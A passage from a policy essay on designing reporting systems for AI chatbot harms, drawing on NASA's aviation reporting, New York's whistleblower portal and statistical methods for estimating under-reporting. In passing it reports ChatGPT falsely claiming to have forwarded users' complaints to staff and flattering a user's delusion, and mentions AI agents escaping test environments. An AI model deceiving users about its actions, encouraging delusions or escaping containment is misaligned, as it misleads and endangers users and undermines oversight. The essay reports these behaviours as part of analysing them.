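| 1976–1979 | NASA | For everyone involved in the incident | More than 5,000 a year |
| From 1979 | NASA | Only for the person who files, with limits | 94,302 in 2017 |

The collapse of the 1968 scheme suggests that protection matters, and the failure of the 1975 program suggests that it isn't enough. By Eisenbraun's account, the FAA had already decided to waive penalties that year, and what changed most in 1976 was the recipient. NASA received 1,464 reports in its first three months, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. (Eisenbraun describes the jump as roughly tenfold, which doesn't fit AOPA's count of zero for the earlier program, but it was large either way.)

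The comparison is imperfect because the FAA also persuaded the main organisations of pilots and controllers, which had opposed the old system, to recommend the new one. Some of the growth since 1979 is due to online forms and increased air traffic.

The 1979 change is the most useful one for anyone designing a reporting system for AI. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, wanted to abolish the waiver because it had stopped 116 cases against airline pilots in two years. After protests and a congressional hearing, he settled for narrowing it to protect only the person who filed the report. Reporting didn't collapse, though some of its later growth may be duplication. Eisenbraun expected more people to report the same incident, since a colleague's report no longer covered them.

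Bond's original plan had kept reports anonymous. Even so, the president of the Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, took it to mean that the FAA would build cases from people's reports, despite three years without a breach. A developer that announces a small change to how it uses reports should expect some users to think the change is much bigger.

Pilots seem to file reports partly as insurance against penalties. AOPA says about 42% of reports have nothing to do with breaking a rule, so up to 58% may involve some risk of a penalty. In the late 1970s, only about 3% of reports concerned a case the FAA was pursuing. The protection brings in far more reports than it ends up covering, because pilots can't know beforehand which ones will need it.

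There is no sign that protecting reporters leads to many useless reports. Of the 1,464 early reports, 1,407 (96%) contained information relevant to safety. These came from trained people who were describing their own work and gave their names, which NASA later removed, so the figure is weak evidence of how useful reports from a web form open to everyone would be.

Copying the design doesn't guarantee the same result. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. An AI reporting system should therefore let people report a product whether or not its developer has signed up.

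### Whether replies keep people reporting

Some companies left the railway system because they thought it ineffective, which suggests that people also want to see results. Pilots had a similar complaint about the FAA's study of near misses in the 1960s and 1970s, believing that the agency had withheld the data from them or manipulated it. Eisenbraun gives this as a reason why their organisations opposed the 1975 program. Institutions can apparently discourage future reporters by mishandling earlier reports.

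But pilots don't seem to need a result for each report. In the first quarter of its reporting program, NASA issued 130 alerts, about one for every 11 reports. The FAA and others had replied to 108 of them and were acting on 70. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, one for every 246 reports. The chance that a report would lead to an alert had fallen by a factor of more than 20, yet about 18 times as many reports were arriving each month.

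Pilots do get the receipt and then the newsletter, which is read over 1.5 million times a year. Each issue shows them that someone reads the reports and that other professionals have made embarrassing mistakes.

This evidence doesn't separate the effect of a reply from that of immunity, and no AI developer seems to have published a test of whether users who get an answer report again. Repeat reporting would be an odd measure for chatbot delusions anyway. A pilot flies every week and may have something to report several times a year, whereas a user like Brooks may never have another such experience. A good reply to him matters mostly for its effect on the people he tells about it.

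A newsletter would reach more of them. An issue for chatbot users could describe, without names, how a man asked a chatbot to report itself and believed it when it said it had. Some readers would recognise their own conversations, as James did when he read about Brooks.

### Where pilots and chatbot users differ

Almost everyone who files an aviation safety report with NASA works in aviation or flies a plane. In February 2026, pilots, cabin crew, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers sent all but 672 of the reports, which NASA lists under "Military/Other". Passengers may also report, but very few can have done so. A chatbot user is like a passenger, and the pilot's counterpart is the engineer who trained the model or the employee who answered the support email.

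The system also does not cover accidents. A pilot who crashes gets no waiver, and NASA forwards the report with the pilot's name on it. Most of the harms in earlier sections were accidents in this sense, because someone had already been hospitalized or lost a job. The aviation model fits near misses better, such as when a user notices on the third day that the chatbot is encouraging a delusion and stops using it. Nobody else hears of such cases, and they could be very informative, but the user has little reason to report them.

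Above all, pilots can avoid a penalty by filing a report, while most chatbot users face no penalty unless they broke the developer's rules or wrote about violence. Many of them want help or redress. The person in Virginia who thought assassins were after them asked the FTC to put them in touch with a human at OpenAI, and filing anonymously would have defeated that purpose.

For such a person, the equivalent of immunity might be a phone call from a trained person, a refund, or a guarantee that the company will preserve the conversation. A dated receipt would also help. The strip NASA returns to pilots matters because it proves when they filed their report. A receipt from an outside body would help someone like Jane Doe prove that she had warned OpenAI about her former partner.

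The difference in penalties also weakens one argument for keeping regulators away from reports. NASA receives pilots' reports and keeps their names from the FAA because the FAA punishes pilots. Most harmed users, however, would be pleased if a regulator punished an AI company. They have more reason to hide their names from the developer than from a regulator, and a regulator can keep those names from the developer as well as a charity can, at least for users who trust the government.

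Pilots have also known about the "NASA form" for decades. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a faulty product complained to the shop or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time. People go to whoever is closest, so hardly any would think of a new independent body, however trustworthy, unless the chatbot linked to it.

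### An exchange for AI companies

A version of the aviation model has been proposed for AI, but it is for organisations. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), written by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other organisations. The alliance has 120 member organisations, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names NASA's system as an example of what the plan is meant to achieve.

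Under the draft, companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. The exchange would notify other affected organisations, look for recurring failures, and publish advice. Where appropriate, it would also publish tests and detection rules that others could run on their own systems. No single company would control its findings.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once clipped restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of an instruction, and he reported it to NASA. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* he accepts the comparison with aviation but objects that the proposed exchange has no equivalent of NASA. Companies would run it, governments would only observe, and the draft gives no role to any international public body. He warns that whoever builds the exchange will decide what counts as an incident.

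Accascina also wants a rule that reports stay confidential and lessons become public, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. The draft leaves publication subject to safety considerations, and a company could be tempted to cite safety to withhold embarrassing lessons. His rule seems right and would be easy to adopt while the plan is still a draft.

A reader named Justin Philip Flores objected that pilots report because doing so gives them limited immunity, and that lawmakers are unlikely to offer AI companies the same so soon after their agents broke out of test environments. He added that controllers can see a plane in the wrong place without any report, while the public learns of an AI failure only when the company chooses to disclose it. AI companies therefore have less reason to want immunity. Accascina conceded the point but answered that a shared record would at least be better than none.

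Supporters could say that security teams already share information about attacks without immunity, because each wants to be warned. That works for break-ins, which threaten every member. It is much less likely to work for a chatbot that encourages delusions, because a company that admits to one mostly gives evidence to people who might sue. The draft doesn't cover that kind of harm, and users could not file with the exchange anyway.

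### New York's portal for AI workers

New York, by contrast, has put the regulator in charge. On 17 September 2026 its attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers who know of dangerous or possibly illegal conduct in AI development to tell the state (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). They can do so through a secure portal, which Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* describes as confidential. The 2019 portal offered more protection because the office didn't need to know the sender's name. That would suit an engineer on a team of six, though what they know could easily identify them.

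The office is openly looking for cases to bring. It can already use the state's data security law and federal hacking law, and from January 2027 it will enforce the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents promptly. NASA, by contrast, told its partners in a presentation that its system is not for whistleblowing or enforcement (NASA (2017)). An AI worker has less reason than a pilot to fear enforcement, because the penalty would fall on the employer. The worker's risk is dismissal, which confidentiality addresses.

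Harmed users may benefit from the alert, though it isn't meant for them. People who work at the company know many facts that users can't get, such as whether anyone read their complaint. A support agent who had seen reports of delusions go unanswered could tell the state. On 17 November, James also announced a unit of lawyers to enforce AI laws, including a law on companion chatbots that takes effect in January, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). If the unit opened a page for users, it could compare their reports with the workers' reports.

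### What anonymity costs

In 1979, NASA's analysts wanted to call back about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those, which left about 5% of reports incomplete. Without contact details, about 16% would have stayed incomplete. The difference is a rough measure of what a recipient loses when it can't ask questions. Chatbot users would probably need to be asked more questions than pilots, since they are less likely to know which facts matter.

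Open forms also attract abuse. In October 2025, New York Attorney General Letitia James's office launched a portal for information about the conduct of federal immigration officers. Straight Arrow's *NY AG Letitia James gets hundreds of taunts, racial slurs*, based on records the outlet requested, found that most submissions over one month were irrelevant. A day after the launch, people sent in pages of racial slurs with fake email addresses. The portal also received a message from someone whose husband had just received a removal notice.

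Asking for an email address evidently didn't stop the trolls, though it may well have put off frightened people. Callisto's pilot did better by admitting anyone with a college email address, which shows that a person belongs to the right group. Developers could use a blind signature to run a similar check without learning who is reporting. The user's app generates a random number and scrambles it. The developer checks that the account is real and signs the scrambled number. The app then unscrambles it, leaving a valid signature on a number the developer has never seen. A report sent with that number must come from a real account, but the developer can't tell which one. If each account got one signature a month, nobody could send a thousand reports. The developer could still identify an account from a quotation, so the method works only for reports without one.

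The most serious drawback of anonymity is that it limits help for people in danger. If someone writes that they plan to kill themselves tonight, the recipient can do little more than show a crisis line on the next screen. If the recipient knows the person's name, a promise of confidentiality needs exceptions, and exceptions scare people. NASA states its exceptions for crimes and accidents in advance. An AI form could do the same, and could let people leave a phone number for use only in an emergency.

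### What each recipient can promise

A developer can't honestly promise anonymity to someone who quotes a conversation stored on its servers, and the reporting form should say so. It can promise things that nobody else can, such as a person who will read the whole conversation, a reply with an account of what happened, a change to the product and, except in stated cases, no ban for what a report reveals. Users have little reason to believe these promises from the company they are complaining about, so outsiders need to be able to check that it keeps them. Publishing how many reports got an answer within a week would do more to persuade users than statements about how much the company cares.

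A regulator can promise to keep a user's name from the company and to use its legal powers if it finds a pattern, but it can't promise to act on every complaint. Its secrecy also depends on public records law. Straight Arrow got the immigration submissions through New York's freedom of information law and printed one sender's full name. A regulator would need an exemption from public records law, like the one California gives to reports of critical safety incidents, before it opened a form for accounts of people's delusions.

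An independent host can promise to delete the names of people who send reports, and once it has, nobody can force it to reveal them. NASA, for example, can't hand over the name of a pilot whose identification strip it has already returned. A charity has no regulation like the FAA's to protect its files, so deletion is its safest policy too. But then it can't contact the person again, support a claim for compensation, or introduce them to others. The Human Line Project does such things for its members, so it has to know who they are. A host could let each person decide, when they file, whether to have their name deleted.

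A host also has to stay independent of whoever funds it. The FAA provides most of the money for NASA's system, but NASA pays for the director so that the regulator does not control it. AOPA reported in 2018 that funding had been flat since 1997, even though the number of reports was setting a record every year. AI developers could fund a host on similar terms, with no say over its staff and no access to its reports.

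A host can't promise that a report will lead to change. NASA only sends alerts, and the FAA and others decide what to do about them. That has worked in aviation because those who receive an alert usually answer. An AI host would have no such tradition, but it could publish every alert, the date it was sent, and whether the developer replied.

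## What can be concluded when only a few people report

The people who stay silent would matter much less if a few reports were enough to work out what had happened to everyone else. Whether the reports are enough depends on what the recipient wants to decide and on whether other evidence shows how many people stayed silent.

Three numbers determine how many reports come in:

reports = users × harm rate × reporting rate

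A developer can count its users and its reports, but these counts give it only the share of users harmed multiplied by the share of harmed users who report. If a product has 100,000 users, a hundred reports could mean that it harmed 1% of them and 10% of those harmed reported it, or just as easily that it harmed 10% and 1% of those harmed reported it.

Problems begin when someone compares two groups. Suppose Group A is adults, Group B is teenagers, and every report is true.

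| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Harm rate | 1% | 2% |
| Harmed people | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Reporting rate | 10% | 2% |
| Reports | 100 | 40 |

An official who sees only the last row would conclude that A suffers two and a half times as much harm as B, and would send help to the wrong group. The ratio of reports is the ratio of harm multiplied by the ratio of reporting rates, here ½ × 5 = 2.5. If the same rates held until there were 1,000 reports from A and 400 from B, the official would reach the same wrong conclusion with more confidence.

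Mengesha and colleagues had the same problem when they used the AI Incident Database to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The matching entries covered two such harms in 2024 and at least 10,014 in 2025. Six of the 12 entries for 2025 described individual cases. The rest included safety tests and a statement by OpenAI about its own users. Much of the apparent five-thousandfold rise therefore came from what organisations chose to publish that year.

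They prefer to compare reports of the same harm over time, because the reporting rate cancels out if it stays the same. They also advise giving no estimate when the plausible answers span more than a hundredfold. The earlier guesses at how many Americans ChatGPT had pushed into delusion or mania ranged from 14 to 504,000, which is far beyond that limit.

### Setting a limit on the difference

One remedy is to assume a limit on how much reporting rates differ. If neither group reports more than five times as readily as the other, a report ratio of 2.5 means that Group A's harm rate is between 0.5 (2.5 ÷ 5) and 12.5 (2.5 × 5) times Group B's. That range includes equal harm, so the ratio doesn't show which group is harmed more. If A had sent 250 reports to B's 40, the ratio would be 6.25, and A's harm rate would have to be at least 1.25 times B's.

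The conclusion depends on the assumed limit on how much reporting rates differ. An official who assumed they differ by at most a factor of two would wrongly conclude from the original figures that A suffers at least 1.25 times as much as B, and could not detect the mistake from the reports.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a statistical test in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. They compare each group with all users in four steps.

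1. Work out the group's share of all users and its share of all reports.
2. Divide the second by the first to get its over-representation. This equals how much more often a member of the group reports than the average user does.
3. Assume a limit on how many reports the group sends for each harmed member, compared with the population as a whole.
4. Divide the over-representation by that limit. The result is the lowest harm rate, relative to the average, that could explain the reports.

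If a group sends 1.75 times as many reports as expected from its share of users, and no group is more than 1.25 times as likely as average to report harm, then that group's harm rate is at least 1.4 times the average.

Group A makes up half the users and sends 71% of the reports, so it is over-represented by a factor of 1.43. If A could report more than 1.43 times as readily as average, we can't conclude that the product harms A more often than average, and A actually reports 2.1 times as readily. The test works better for smaller groups, because a group with half of all users can be at most twofold over-represented. If teenagers were 5% of users and sent 20% of the reports, they would be over-represented fourfold. Assuming they reported at most twice as readily as average, we could conclude that the product harmed them at least twice as often as average.

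A second version of the method estimates how common the harm is within a group, but it needs more assumptions. Suppose a group is 1.5 times over-represented, its unharmed members report as often as the average user, and its harmed members report twice as often. Then half the group must have been harmed. This version works badly for rare harms. In the example above, a harmed member of Group A reports about 140 times as often as the average user, and nobody could know that without already knowing the reporting rate.

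### How many reports the test needs

The test checks every group after each new report, with a threshold high enough to keep the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group below a chosen level.

Dai and colleagues replayed reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination, using the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) run by the American health agencies CDC and FDA. With 29 groups defined by age and sex, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the statistical method and how much over-representation it required. The reports reached those totals between 22 February and 20 April 2021, before the studies that confirmed young men as the worst-affected group. However, the team had the advantage of already knowing to look at myocarditis, which doctors had spotted through individual cases.

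A second, harder trial used simulated complaints from people whom three large American lenders had refused a mortgage. It aimed to flag any group whose financially healthy members were turned down at least 1.2 times as often as average. When the applicants with the best grounds for complaint were the most likely to complain, and the test assumed that all groups reported equally readily, the team's preferred method needed about 640 reports. The more cautious assumption, that a group might report 1.5 times as readily as average, raised that to about 16,400. By comparison, the Human Line Project collected only 414 accounts in its first year or so.

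Nobody knows what limit would be reasonable for chatbots. In the Internet Matters survey of British children, vulnerable children were 1.6 times as likely as others to have reported a harm, and reporting rates differed more than threefold between kinds of harm. A limit of two might be defensible for two groups of children who faced the same harm in the same country, but it would be reckless for comparing adults who lost money with teenagers who became attached to a companion chatbot.

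A more serious limitation for anyone worried about silent users is that the test only flags groups that send more than their share of reports. It would never flag Group B, which has twice the harm but sends 29% of the reports. The test can confirm that a group that reports a lot is worse off, but it can't find a group that is worse off and doesn't report.

### Counting repeat reports

The limit on reporting rates is an assumption, but analysts can sometimes measure the rates instead. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) measured them for New York's 311 service, through which residents tell the city about problems such as damaged trees. The city doesn't know when a tree fell or how many fallen trees went unreported. A neighbourhood may send few reports because few trees fell or because few residents report them, and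 the researchers proved that the first report of each incident isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Repeat reports about the same fallen tree can be used to estimate how often people report. The first report establishes that the tree is down. The analysts then count further reports from other people until an inspector arrives or a set period ends, and divide the total by the number of days they counted, summed across all trees. Suppose ten trees each lie for five days after the first report, and 25 more reports come in. That is 25 reports over 50 days, or one every two days for each tree. If people report at a steady rate, the trees had lain there for an average of two days before the first report.

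The reporting rate also gives the share of incidents that nobody reports. At one report every two days, a tree cleared away after five days has about an 8% chance of never being reported. Where residents report a third as often, the chance is 43%.

A threefold difference of this kind is realistic. Using 223,416 requests about street trees from 2017 to 2020, Liu and colleagues found that some neighbourhoods reported three times as quickly as others, even after allowing for the type and severity of the problem. Denser, richer and whiter areas, and those with more graduates, reported faster. The first report of a dangerous tree in poor condition took an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. The estimates held up when checked against storms, where the analysts knew roughly when the trees had come down. However, the simple model didn't explain why about two-thirds of incidents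 attracted no further reports, so the analysts had to allow for these separately.

Many users encounter a faulty model update independently, just as many people come across the same fallen tree, and the developer also knows when the fault began. Suppose that a fault every user can see brings in 200 reports a day. If the same fault appeared only in a language that one user in 10,000 speaks, and those users were just as willing to report, the developer should expect one report every 50 days. It would then know not to take a month without reports as a sign that the model works well in that language.

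The method breaks down for private chats. Liu and colleagues say it doesn't easily handle private incidents, such as bed bugs in an apartment or food poisoning, because the people who might report them tend to talk to one another. Brooks's delusion happened to him alone, and his several emails to OpenAI would count as repeat reports from one caller, which the New York analysts removed from their data. If a wife and a sister had both written in, they would probably have talked first. Viral complaints have a similar problem, since within a day or two of the April 2025 update, some people were posting about ChatGPT's flattery because others had.

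A developer could avoid part of this problem by treating the model's fault, rather than the user's harm, as the incident. ChatGPT falsely told both Brooks and a subscriber in Pennsylvania that it had passed their complaints to staff. Independent reports like theirs could show how long such a fault usually goes unnoticed, but not how many people it misled. Someone would also have to recognise when differently worded reports describe the same fault.

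### Comparing two lists

Another way to estimate how many people stayed silent needs no shared event, only two lists of harmed people. Ecologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With n1 people on the first list, n2 on the second and m on both, the estimated total is

N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose a support group has 200 members harmed by a chatbot, a regulator has complaints from 50 people, and five people appear on both lists. The group then includes 10% of the regulator's complainants. If those complainants are typical of all harmed users, the group also includes 10% of all harmed users, so there are 2,000 in total. The two lists name 245 different people, so the other 1,755 told neither the group nor the regulator.

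With an overlap of only five people, chance can change the estimate a lot. An overlap of three would have given 3,333, and an overlap of seven would have given 1,429.

A bigger problem is that the two lists have to be independent, meaning that people on one are as likely as anyone else to be on the other. If support-group members avoid regulators and so are half as likely to complain to one, the expected overlap falls to 2.5 people and the estimate doubles to 4,000, even though the number of people harmed is the same. If the group helps its members file complaints, the overlap might rise to 20, and the estimate would fall to 500.

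Both kinds of dependence seem likely for chatbot harms. People who distrust the authorities may prefer a peer group, but the Human Line Project has also put members in touch with lawyers and researchers. Brooks, for example, would appear on the lists of OpenAI's support desk, a support group, a court and several newspapers. An analyst who knows which effect is stronger can still use the estimate. It is an upper bound on the true number if members avoid the regulator, and a lower bound if the group sends them there.

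Even if the lists are independent, the formula covers only people who had some chance of appearing on either one. James could not have joined a list of harmed users while he believed he was rescuing ChatGPT, and Sophie Rottenberg told nobody. There could be many people like them, and the estimate would be the same.

The analyst also has to recognise the same person on both lists, which is impossible with anonymous reports. Outsiders can't match people in the FTC's redacted complaints, but the FTC and a support group could do so by using the same secret formula to turn each email address into a code and comparing only the codes. Anyone who gave them different addresses would count as two people, which would shrink the overlap and raise the estimate.

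### What officials do with vaccine and finance complaints

American officials already work with incomplete reports. Staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), for example, look for patterns across voluntary reports from patients and mandatory reports from manufacturers and health professionals.

They can do this despite under-reporting because they know roughly how many people of each age and sex received the vaccine, and they have an estimate of how often the illness occurs anyway, which for myocarditis is at most about two cases per million doses. If genuine reports alone exceed the number of cases expected without the vaccine, counting the missing reports would only strengthen the conclusion. Nobody has either figure for chatbots. Delusions are also much more common than myocarditis, and most have nothing to do with AI. Seven complaints to the FTC are far fewer than the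 number of chatbot users who would have become ill anyway.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) handles complaints one at a time. According to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), it received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025 and sent 90% of them to the companies concerned. Companies closed 53% with only an explanation and 37% by fixing something, such as an error in a credit report. Fewer than 1% led to a payment.

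Patterns in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) have led to enforcement, although Dai and colleagues knew of no such cases in their 2026 paper. *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra on the Navient Enforcement Action* describes a referral from the bureau, based on consumer complaints, that led the Justice Department and a banking regulator to act against the student lender Sallie Mae and its successor Navient in 2014. The companies had to pay nearly $100 million for overcharging almost 78,000 members of the armed forces. PIRG's *CFPB complaints help recover $90 million for servicemembers* quotes an earlier official warning about the pattern, in which active-duty borrowers complained that lenders told them they had to resubmit their military orders every year to keep a cap on their interest rate.

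The bureau also relied on the number of complaints in its database in its own January 2017 lawsuit against a large student loan company, according to Sabry and Cen's *What Does the CFPB Complaint Database Tell Us* (2018). A raw count is weak evidence against a company with more than 12 million borrowers, which would attract many complaints even if it treated people well. CFPB's *The Bureau's Enforcement Work* lists consumer complaints among the sources that may lead the bureau to open an investigation. The contrast with VAERS still holds for most complaints.

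In the 2014 case, officials learned from the complaints which practice to look at, and they could presumably count the victims from the lender's own records. The case didn't depend on knowing what share of the armed forces had complained.

### When reporting rates change suddenly

The finance database also shows the risk of assuming limits. Complaints to the CFPB rose about 19-fold, from about 352,400 in 2019 to 6.6 million in 2025, almost entirely because of complaints about credit reports. Credit bureaus surely did not become 19 times worse. The CFPB blames credit repair firms and others who misuse the process. It says that language models and AI agents let bad actors flood the process with duplicate and spurious complaints, which makes it harder to use the data to monitor risk.

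The complaints are also spread unevenly across states. In 2025, people in Georgia sent about 22 times as many per head as people in Vermont. Georgians may well have more trouble with credit reports, but the gap is probably too large for harm alone to explain. For mortgages, which draw far fewer complaints, the gap was under threefold. An official who had assumed that the likelihood of reporting a problem differed at most fivefold between states would have drawn confident and probably false conclusions about Georgia. Any reporting form for AI harms that became a route to compensation could attract the same kind of bulk filing.

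In August 2026 the bureau stopped publishing complainants' own accounts. According to Mondaq's *CFPB Stops Publishing Consumer Complaint Narratives And Visualizations*, the bureau's reasons included that the accounts are unverified and come from people with bad experiences rather than a representative sample of customers. The bureau will still collect complaints and share them with the FTC and other regulators.

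Pluta (2026), in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, replies that the bureau never claimed the complaints were representative, and that it published an account only after the company confirmed that the writer was a customer. Both sides are right about the facts. The complaints can't be used to rank companies by how well they treat people, but they can point to practices worth investigating. According to ProPublica's *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, complaints led its reporters to a lending operation owned by a Wisconsin tribe. One borrower objected to paying over $11,000 for a $1,200 loan at an annual rate of 790%. If that account was accurate, it showed that such loans existed, even if few other borrowers had complained.

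### What one report can justify

Chatbot reports can be as informative as that borrower's, because a transcript shows what the chatbot wrote. Brooks's transcript is enough to establish that ChatGPT invented a report to OpenAI and told him more than 50 times that his discovery was real. Establishing that he would have stayed well without ChatGPT is harder, and usually requires a comparison with people who didn't use it. Officials likewise need many cases and a comparison to tell whether a vaccine causes myocarditis, because a case after vaccination usually looks the same whether or not the vaccine caused it.

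| Decision | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Offer the person help and preserve the conversation | One report, even before anyone has checked it |
| Open an investigation | One credible report of serious harm |
| Fix a fault that staff can reproduce | One report with enough detail |
| Conclude that one group suffers more than another | Reports, the size of each group, and a defensible limit on how far reporting differs |
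| Conclude that a harm is becoming more common | Counts from two periods, the number of users in each, and a stable reporting rate |
| Conclude that one chatbot is safer than another, or that a feature does more good than harm | A harm rate |

The EU's AI Act already follows the second row. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a developer's report of a serious incident triggers an individual investigation, with no need to show that the problem is widespread.

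Confirmed reports also set a minimum for the number of cases. If investigators confirm that a chatbot encouraged three people to kill themselves, the true number is at least three, whatever the reporting rate. Three cases of a harm that serious are enough to justify changing the product. For a milder harm, the minimum gives little help in making that decision. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will give some of them bad advice about their taxes, and even if a thousand complain, it could still make mistakes less often than a human adviser.

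A developer that needs a rate can search its own logs for the behavior a credible report describes, which is better than estimating how many users stayed silent. After Brooks wrote in, for example, OpenAI could have counted the conversations in which ChatGPT claimed to have alerted its staff. That would give the rate of the behavior, and following up with a sample of those users would show how many it had harmed. Outsiders can't run this search, so a regulator with a handful of complaints would do better to demand that the developer run it than to multiply the complaints by a guess at how many users didn't report.

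None of these calculations helps the people who stayed silent. The two lists in the example suggest that 1,755 people told neither the support group nor the regulator, but they don't identify them. If some are still in danger, someone has to find them or give them a reason to come forward.
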